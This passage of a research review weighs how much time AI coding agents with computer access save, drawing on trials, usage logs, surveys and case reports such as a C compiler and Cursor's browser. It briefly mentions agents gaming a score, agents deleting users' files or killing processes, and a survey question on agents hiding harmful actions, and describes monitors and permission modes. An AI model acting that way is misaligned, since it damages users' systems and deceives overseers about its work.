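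The two averages also measure different things. The Copilot average covers the whole task from start to finish, while the OpenHands average covers only the time between rounds of the agent's work, when the student read the result and wrote a new message. Including the agent's working time raises the OpenHands average to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore needed less of the students' attention but didn't produce a correct answer any sooner. That helps only users who have something else to do while the agent works, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there".

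The results varied by task. No student completed either data problem in time with Copilot, while some did with OpenHands. Bug fixing seemed hardest for the students and showed the smallest time saving. But only about seven students did each kind of task, and the differences between the kinds weren't statistically significant. Students with more programming experience seemed to gain more from the agent, though with 20 people that could easily be chance too. The field experiments with assistants, by contrast, found the largest gains among less experienced developers.

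Much of the saving was in software setup and debugging. Copilot could explain an error about a missing package, but the student still had to run the commands. One student needed about eight minutes, a fifth of the session, to get the environment working. Students using OpenHands rarely had to prompt it about setup. To test code, most told the agent to run it and then asked about the changes, while Copilot users ran the code themselves.

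These are the handoffs that system-level access is supposed to remove. However, OpenHands ran in a web application that the researchers provided, while Copilot ran in the students' own editors, so some of the setup saving may come from the hosted environment rather than the agent. Hosting also meant that the students got these benefits without giving the agent full access to their own laptops.

The saving came with a weaker grasp of the code. In a survey afterwards, 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another was surprised to get ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. Students found the agent less mentally tiring and said it let them do things they couldn't do before, but they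 still tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company that makes OpenHands. They published the unfavorable survey results, but an independent replication would be more convincing. The experiment also compared two different products rather than two levels of access to the same one. Students could choose among several models in Copilot but had only Claude Sonnet 3.7 in OpenHands. Copilot also had its own agent mode, which proposed edits and commands for the user to accept.

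### A trial in which AI slowed experts down

Students working on unfamiliar code have a lot to gain from an agent that can navigate it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied experienced developers working on code they knew well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

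The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The measure of AI's effect was

*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1*,

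so a positive result means that AI made the work slower.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. Before the trial, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged how much difference AI made. They couldn't observe that difference directly, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. These findings are a good reason to distrust users' own reports of how much time an agent saves them.

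To find out where the time went, Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and reading what came back. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five of them:

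- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

Lack of access isn't on this list. Cursor's agent could search and edit files, run any command and keep working on a problem without constant input. The trial doesn't separate developers who used the agent from those who only chatted, so it can't isolate the effect of access. But it shows that a tool with broad access can still slow developers down if they have to repair too much of its work.

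The result is out of date as a guide to current agents, because the tools tested were state of the art in the first half of 2025 but are far weaker than those of late 2026. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected more reliable systems to speed up even this group. The gap between felt and measured speed depends less on the particular model, although later agents may have narrowed it by actually making work faster.

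### Why the follow-up is hard to trust

METR tried to update the result by running a second trial with newer tools, which METR (2026) reported in February. The trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
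| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

When METR reports "a speedup of -18%", the number is the change in time, as in the formula above, so the minus sign means that the work took less time, not more. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown.

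METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. Its main concern is that the people and tasks that stayed in the trial were probably the ones for which AI mattered least. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

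One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

The first trial had some of the same problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post by a participant, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This selection may have made the 2025 slowdown look worse than it was. It probably got stronger as agents improved, because developers gave up more by working without them.

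Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were slower than the rest, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents that work alone also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Several developers started an agent and then worked on something unrelated until it finished. If the agent runs for an hour and the developer attends to it for 15 minutes, the task took 60 minutes of elapsed time but only 15 minutes of the developer's time. Chen and colleagues could separate the two because they had a log of the agent's actions. METR relied on developers to report their own time, which some of them found hard to estimate.

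*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's published data, gives some idea of how much selection could matter. It estimates a time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%. This assumption is deliberately generous, and nobody can check it because the missing tasks never entered the trial.

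METR is considering several new designs, each with a weakness. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers would probably refuse to join. METR also plans to make more use of questionnaires and records of how developers use agents.

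### Experiments that vary access or supervision

Even a perfect version of METR's trial wouldn't show someone who already has an agent what to let it do. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that the randomized field experiments compare having AI with not having it. They don't give everyone the same agent and vary how much of the computer it can reach or how often it has to stop and ask for permission.

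A much larger trial from August 2026 has the same limitation. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company in India to work without AI, with GitHub Copilot and a weaker Claude model, or with Copilot and a choice of stronger ones. The trial's registration doesn't include results. The eventual results will show how much a better model helps, but not what broader access or fewer prompts would add.

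The closest thing to a randomized test of access is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 54 students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files, and they could accept or reject each change. The other group had a chatbot that couldn't see their code. Both tools used GPT-4.1, so any difference in results can't be due to one group having a better model.

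The students with the agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner, but they did much worse than the chatbot group when answering questions about their own code without looking at it. In a last task, everyone extended their website with only the chatbot to help. The agent group began with better code but didn't do much better on this task. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

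This test result supports what Chen's students said about understanding in a survey. It also matters for supervision, because people who don't know their own code will struggle to judge the agent's next change to it. Students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those who let edits through automatically scored 62%, but the two groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the first had known more to begin with.

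The study probably overstates how much file access speeds up work. Balepur and colleagues limited the chatbot to answering syntax questions and giving snippets of at most five lines, because they wanted students to write the code themselves. An ordinary chatbot would have written whole functions for them to paste in.

Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, isolated one part of computer access, the ability to run code, in a test without human users. They gave six models 40 statistical programming tasks. The models succeeded 84% of the time when they could only write a script, and 97% of the time when they could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop, which cost 3.4 times as much. Most of the gain came from letting the model revise its script.

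Running the code eliminated almost all the failures in which a script crashed or left out a result, but only about half of those in which the script ran normally and returned a wrong number. An agent can correct errors that show up in its environment, so the ones that reach the user are mostly those that nothing has flagged. Galiani and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to check code that seems to work.

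*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these experiments that varied supervision. In it, 48 people oversaw a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In some rounds they checked the agent's work only at the end, and in others the agent also stopped for checks at a few points along the way. Zhou and colleagues chose these points with a model that minimizes expected time, based on how long it takes to confirm a result, find an error and redo the steps, and how likely each step is to be right.

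The intermediate checks cut the average round by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the error came early, because the agent had built less on top of it, but made the round about 4.5% longer when the error came late. People also needed 38% less time for each check, since they had fewer steps to look through.

But this agent was very unreliable. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step had an 87.5% to 93% chance of being right, so only about a third of whole tasks would succeed, and six of the seven rounds each person did contained an error. If each step were right 99% of the time, an agent would complete 12 steps without a mistake in 89% of cases, and people would find no errors in most checks. The checks also differed from permission prompts, because they covered several finished steps at once and the simulated errors only wasted time. Other researchers have tested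 whether people notice dangerous commands when asked to approve them, but those tests don't measure speed.

Even good measurements of speed might not be comparable. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. Time saved on a task may also be lost later. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual tasks led to much smaller gains in finished software.

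The missing trial would give working developers the same agent and randomly assign it to run with permission prompts, with automated review, in a sandbox or in bypass mode. The researchers would record how much time the developers spent, how long the work took to finish and how much of it was correct. A few weeks might be enough to measure a large difference in speed, but measuring damage would take far longer. If an unsupervised agent had a 0.5% chance of wiping a disk each day, 100 developers working for ten days would lose about five disks in total. If the same number of developers using a safeguard lost half as many, the researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguard had worked or the difference was due to chance.

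## Usage records and surveys on productivity

Until somebody runs such a trial, most evidence about current agents must come from ordinary work. Researchers and vendors have agent session logs, counts of the code people produce, and workers' own estimates. These cover far more work than the experiments, and much of it is recent. But they don't show how long the same people would have taken without an agent, so someone always has to estimate that.

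### Estimating time savings from transcripts

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tried a cheaper alternative to trials. She collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. For each person on each day, she estimated how long the work would have taken without AI and how long the person spent on it with AI, then used the two estimates to calculate a time savings factor.

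To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results by hand. It was instructed to count no time for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

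To measure time spent with AI, Deng divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window once if the person typed at least one message in it, even if they were typing to several agents. If someone writes to three agents just after 10:00 and doesn't write again until 11:00, that counts as 20 minutes, however long the agents ran. If the model estimates that the results would have taken three hours by hand, the factor is 9. This rule can overstate the time, because one short message counts as ten minutes, or understate it, because half an hour of reading code without typing counts as nothing.

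The factors ran from about 1.5 to 13, including statistical uncertainty. Deng treats them as a "soft upper bound" on the real gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- People use agents for things they wouldn't otherwise do. For one staff member, this applied to almost half of the estimated time in a small sample.
- They choose the tasks on which they expect the agent to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their work.
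- Specialists would do their own tasks faster than the generic engineer the model had in mind.
- The model tends to overestimate. Deng compared it with 34 human estimates, and it was usually within a factor of two or three but mostly too high.

The model's estimates were too high partly because it tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also analyzed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone started over. When Deng asked several colleagues to estimate their own factors for a few days, every answer was lower than her best estimate for that person. Someone who saved even more time with other AI tools could exceed the bound, though Deng doubts that this happened at METR.

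The people with the highest factors tended to run more agents at once.

| Staff member | Average number of main agents running | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 |

Staff member A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes lets an agent run for one to three hours or more while he starts others. This would be hard if each agent stopped every few minutes for approval, so the pattern fits the argument that unattended agents save the most time. But A also used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on an average active day, far longer than anyone else, and Deng didn't compare permission settings. She points out that the extra tasks people do in parallel may be worth less. Still, developers in METR's first trial worked on one task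 at a time, so the trial could have missed gains of this kind.

### What a fourfold saving does to a working day

Even an accurate factor applies only to the work people do with the agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. If those hours stay fixed, the researcher gets through as much in a day as would otherwise take 20 hours:

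*(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 2.5*

Now suppose that the researcher has to do the same mix of work as before AI, half coding and half meetings. The coding shrinks from four hours to one, but the meetings still take four, so a day's work takes five hours instead of eight:

*8 ÷ (4 ÷ 4 + 4 ÷ 1) = 1.6*

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The figure of 2.5 assumes that four times as much code is four times as valuable, even if the researcher writes some of it only because it now takes less time. The figure of 1.6 leaves out any benefit from shifting toward work that the agent makes easier. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that this is a familiar problem in economics, where people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. The answer depends on whether the share of time spent on AI-assisted work was measured before or after people adopted AI.

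METR (2026) concludes that the gain in the value of someone's work normally lies between the two:

*gain on the old mix of tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on the new mix of tasks*

In METR's main example, value is the square root of the product of the amounts of two kinds of work, so neither kind is much use alone. For Deng's researcher, this formula gives a gain of exactly 2. The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, which the developers in METR's first trial didn't do.

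The gap widens as agents improve. If coding becomes 10 times faster, the same day gives a gain of 5.5 with fixed hours but only 1.8 with the original mix of work. The gain with the original mix can't exceed 2 while half of the work takes as long as before, even if coding becomes instantaneous. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". These tasks may be worth doing, but the speedup on them is a poor measure of their value.

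### Why 25% more pull requests may not be an effect of auto mode

Anthropic has published one figure that bears directly on supervision. It reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers usually review before adding them to a program. Anthropic attributes the increase to fewer interruptions, but doesn't say whom it compared these users with.

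If the comparison was with developers who didn't use auto mode, the auto mode users may already have been more productive. If it was between the same people before and after they started using auto mode, they may have turned it on when they had a lot to do. For example, a developer who normally submits eight pull requests a week might turn on auto mode just as a deadline pushes the number to ten, which would be a 25% increase even if auto mode had no effect.

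It is also unclear which mode people used before auto mode. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Anyone who switched from that mode already saw few permission prompts, so auto mode could not have removed many.

Demirer and colleagues tried much harder to find a fair comparison. They combined public GitHub records with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. Because people tend to adopt new tools during busy periods, they matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The one-year gap excludes developers who secretly use AI from the comparison group, but anything else that changed during the year can look like an effect of the tool.

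Demirer and colleagues found that agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but finished releases by only 20%. They attribute the smaller rise in releases to later stages, such as review, which still depend on people. They also found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps in any of the four.

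*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, in a sample of 718. After a company adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, close to Anthropic's figure of 25%. But the number of completed issues, which are the work items a company tracks until the code is in use, didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revising. So even if auto mode caused the whole 25% increase, Anthropic's customers might not be finishing 25% more software.

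A comparison group can also change conclusions about oversight. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects with no visible agent activity. The adopters differed from this group in writing much longer descriptions of their changes and testing somewhat more. Awan concludes that the looser reviews reflect a wider trend rather than the use of agents. However, the comparison group may have used AI privately, as Demirer and colleagues feared in their own study, so AI could still be part of the cause.

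### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Some of the largest reported increases come from companies that build agents. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May.

Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic writes that it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. This timing is consistent with the idea that removing handoffs between engineer and model raises output. But the models also improved a great deal over the same period, and the graph doesn't show how much of the rise came from each change. Anthropic also warns that lines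 of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out how much extra research the code represents. Kwa starts with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI speeds up only the coding, then

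*gain in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)*

If coding takes up half of working time and the amount of code increases eightfold, the model gives a productivity gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The gain is less than eightfold because extra code is worth less when the rest of the work hasn't grown with it.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If they had spent only a third of their time coding, the gain would be exactly 2. His other assumptions matter less. The gain hardly changed when he varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. His central estimate is about 2.5.

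The estimate also assumes that a line of today's code is worth as much as a line of older code, which is probably its weakest point. In METR's first trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had access. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, a rough central figure from that trial, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. Some of the code may also do things that aren't much needed. Kwa has seen people at METR build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo an entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

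The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but some may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one number. Rush suggests that the real increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5 times, for which the formula gives a gain of only 1.6 times. But Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which probably makes his estimate too low.

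Research progress also depends on computing power, so a 2.8-fold gain for each researcher would speed up the company's overall progress by less than that. Kwa estimates an overall speedup of about 1.8 times, using another researcher's estimate of how much researchers' work and computing power each contribute. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

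Epoch AI, a research organization, looked for a similar change at OpenAI. It adapted Deng's method to the public code of Codex, had three models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would take without AI, and focused on the 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do that much in a day unaided, so if the estimates are right, AI must have helped.

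The estimates are uncertain, though. For the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. The 2% represents only two of 101 working days, and the share was about 1% in the next two quarters. Epoch AI splits each pull request evenly over the days on which its author saved changes, so a week of work saved all at once could look like one extraordinarily productive day. The result is again an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Even so, the rise from 1% at the end of 2025 to 8% is too large to be chance, and the method stayed the same.

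### Asking people about value instead of speed

Surveys can include people whose work isn't public. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. But when METR asked about the value they produced, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the question's wording.

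For the speed question, respondents estimated how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For the value questions, they estimated, for example, how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

METR uses the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while all other work takes as long as before. Measured by speed, the week looks 3.9 times as productive (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). The gain in value can be much smaller, because the academic might not have built the website at all without AI.

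Even the lower figures give good reasons for doubt. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Answers to some of the value questions should have matched but didn't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

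METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the last two.

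Anthropic's own employees reported a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. It still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

METR also asked its respondents what permissions they gave their agents, how they reviewed the work, and whether an agent had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide it. It hasn't published an analysis of those answers. The answers could show whether people who give agents more permissions report larger gains, but not that the permissions caused those gains.

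### What people do with the access

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of what people use an agent with command-line access for. A model classified about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main purpose. Of these sessions, 56% were for writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents, and 17% were for operating software, such as deploying, configuring or monitoring a program. Another 14% were for planning changes or exploring existing systems, and 13% were for analyzing data or writing documents.

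Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing doubled from about 10% to 20%. A chat window can't deploy a program, so the growth in operating software depends on the agent's access to the computer. That growth also brings agents closer to the running systems where a mistake affects other people.

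Most people direct AI agents by setting goals rather than choosing individual steps. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The agent took about ten actions per user message on average.

Many of the users aren't programmers. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer builds a script that flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs succeeded, with firm evidence such as a passed test, 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Knowing the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, people who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded by the same standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge.

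These success rates are based on a model's judgments, and Anthropic didn't measure how long the work would have taken by hand. A successful session could still have taken the lawyer longer than reading the contracts. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of use and probably get the least supervision.

Measurements of how much time such agents save outside software are lacking. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) covered many occupations, but studied conversations with a chatbot rather than agents with access to a computer. They estimated that Claude cut the time for the tasks people brought to it by 80% and could raise overall productivity by about 17%. METR thinks the 17% is probably too high, because someone who translates one paragraph five times as fast with Claude may not do all their translation work five times as fast.

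Demirer and colleagues cite studies of law, consulting, customer support and writing, but note that most estimates so far concern early chatbots and code completion. They warn that their results may not apply to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. The gain from full access could well be smaller in an office job, where the agent often has no test to run to check its work.

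## Case reports of long tasks finished without supervision

Averages are a poor guide to the jobs that depend most on access, in which an agent works for hours or days while its user does something else. Case reports describe such jobs individually. In most of them, "autonomous" means that nobody approved the agent's individual actions. People still chose the task, set up the agent's working environment and judged the result, which in one case took two researchers nearly a month.

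### Errands on a Mac and overnight runs at Nuro

In 2025 the software developer Peter Steinberger ran Claude Code in bypass mode on his own Mac for two months and reported no incidents. He estimated that it saved him an hour a day. His subscription cost $200 a month, or $10 per saved hour at 20 working days a month.

Most of the jobs were short. The agent converted about 40 blog posts to a new format in 20 minutes, along with their images and redirects. It recorded the user's code changes, submitted them and fixed whatever failed the automatic checks. When he moved to a new Mac, he gave the agent his backup disk and asked it to restore his settings, tools and packages. It wrote a plan, followed it and had the machine ready in under an hour. For another project, it created private keys and stored them in the keychain, where macOS keeps passwords.

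Steinberger kept hourly backups and a complete copy of his disk in case of accidents, which protected him against deletions but not leaks. At 95% confidence, his two months without an accident rule out only rates above about one accident every 20 days. Other users have reported that agents deleted their files. The figure of an hour a day is Steinberger's own impression, and the developers METR studied got that kind of estimate wrong.

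Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for work that continues after its engineers stop for the day. Vorwerck describes one agent that Kai Zhou, a staff software engineer, started at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou's team gives such agents a score to improve. An agent studies cases that the driving software missed, proposes a change, runs experiments and uses the results to plan its next attempt. Another Nuro team has an agent reduce a program's memory use.

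The runs at Nuro have some supervision, although nobody has to approve each step. Auto mode's second model reviews the agent's actions, and engineers have forbidden the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Vorwerck's article, which Anthropic published to promote auto mode, doesn't give the cost of the night's work or say whether Nuro adopted the three changes.

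An agent with a score can check whether a change helped, so it can keep working without a person. But it may also raise the score without improving the software. An agent told to reduce the number of missed obstacles could do so by making the software report obstacles everywhere, unless the score also counts false alarms.

Even the enthusiasts in Vorwerck's article keep some work out of auto mode. Zhou goes back to approving actions when the agent reviews a colleague's code, because another person receives the comments. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches the company's live systems.

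### A C compiler for $20,000

People have also managed such long runs by turning off permission prompts inside a closed environment, though Zhou thinks only auto mode makes them possible. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler in February 2026. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

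Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the agents in bypass mode. Each worked without internet access in its own container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Whenever a session ended, a short script started another. An agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the project and then merged its changes with the other agents' changes.

One agent accidentally ran a command that killed every copy of the shell it was using, including the one that kept restarting the agent. The agent was running in a container, so only that one worker stopped. On a developer's own machine, the command could also have killed anything else running in copies of that shell.

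The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build the core of the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini approved no individual actions, but he did a lot of work before and during the run. He chose the project, set out parts of the design and collected the tests. During the run, he watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents' new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. Most of his effort went into the agents' environment, including these tests and checks.

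The agents also got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, which is one huge task rather than hundreds of small ones. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest of Linux with GCC, an established one. If the result failed to run, the fault was among the randomly selected files, and further rounds could narrow it down. For example, if one file in 1,000 is faulty, halving the number of files to check each time finds it in ten rounds. Each agent could then work on different files.

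Few software projects have a finished product to compare against, or test suites as thorough as those for C. Carlini warns that without these checks, the agents would have solved the wrong problem.

Even with these advantages, the compiler has serious gaps. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its tools for the last steps of producing a program were still unreliable. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because repairs kept breaking other things. He had tested earlier models on the same project, and the previous model's compiler could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software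 they have never checked themselves.

### A browser that "kind of works"

The best-known dispute over an unsupervised build concerns a web browser. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor, the code editor company, had run for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code for a browser. Cursor's chief executive said online that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

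Cursor's engineers first gave all their agents equal status and let them claim tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor replaced this with a hierarchy in which planning agents create tasks, workers carry them out and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue.

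In Willison's (2026) interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each large machine. Once a run had started, the engineers could stop it but not steer it, so they could influence the work only beforehand, through the instructions and material they supplied. The agents had copies of the official web standards and compared screenshots of their pages with reference images.

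Cursor did not publish the cost, but Lin writes that the agents used trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to measure model use. At the compiler project's average price, one trillion tokens would have cost more than $9 million. Cursor mostly used other models and may have paid far less.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). embedding-shapes checked the last 100 recorded versions and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. Cursor had also supplied no build instructions and no version known to work.

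Cursor then added instructions. On January 19, Willison followed them and got a working browser window, which he described in his note on *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own blog were readable, although some buttons and quotation marks looked wrong. Willison doesn't say whether agents or engineers had made the repairs.

Both accounts can be true, judging by Lin's interview. Cursor let agents leave small errors in the code, because requiring every version to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for one another. Lin said that other agents usually fixed such errors within a few versions. At a peak rate of at least 1,000 versions an hour, 100 versions would cover at most six minutes of work, so their failure doesn't prove that the browser never ran. But Cursor could easily have published a working version. Without one, outsiders had only a screenshot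 and a video to judge by.

The browser was also less complete and less original than "from scratch" suggests. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was still turned off at the time of the interview. The agents had used existing libraries for parts of the browser, including some of the page layout, because Lin had never told them which components to write themselves. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine instead of waiting for the agents that were writing one.

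Embedding-shapes was annoyed enough to try building a browser as well. According to Willison's *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, one person directing one Codex agent built it in three days. The browser has 20,000 lines of code, renders web pages and uses no outside Rust libraries. The comparison suggests that a person's guidance can replace a great deal of computing, although lines of code are a poor measure of what a browser can do.

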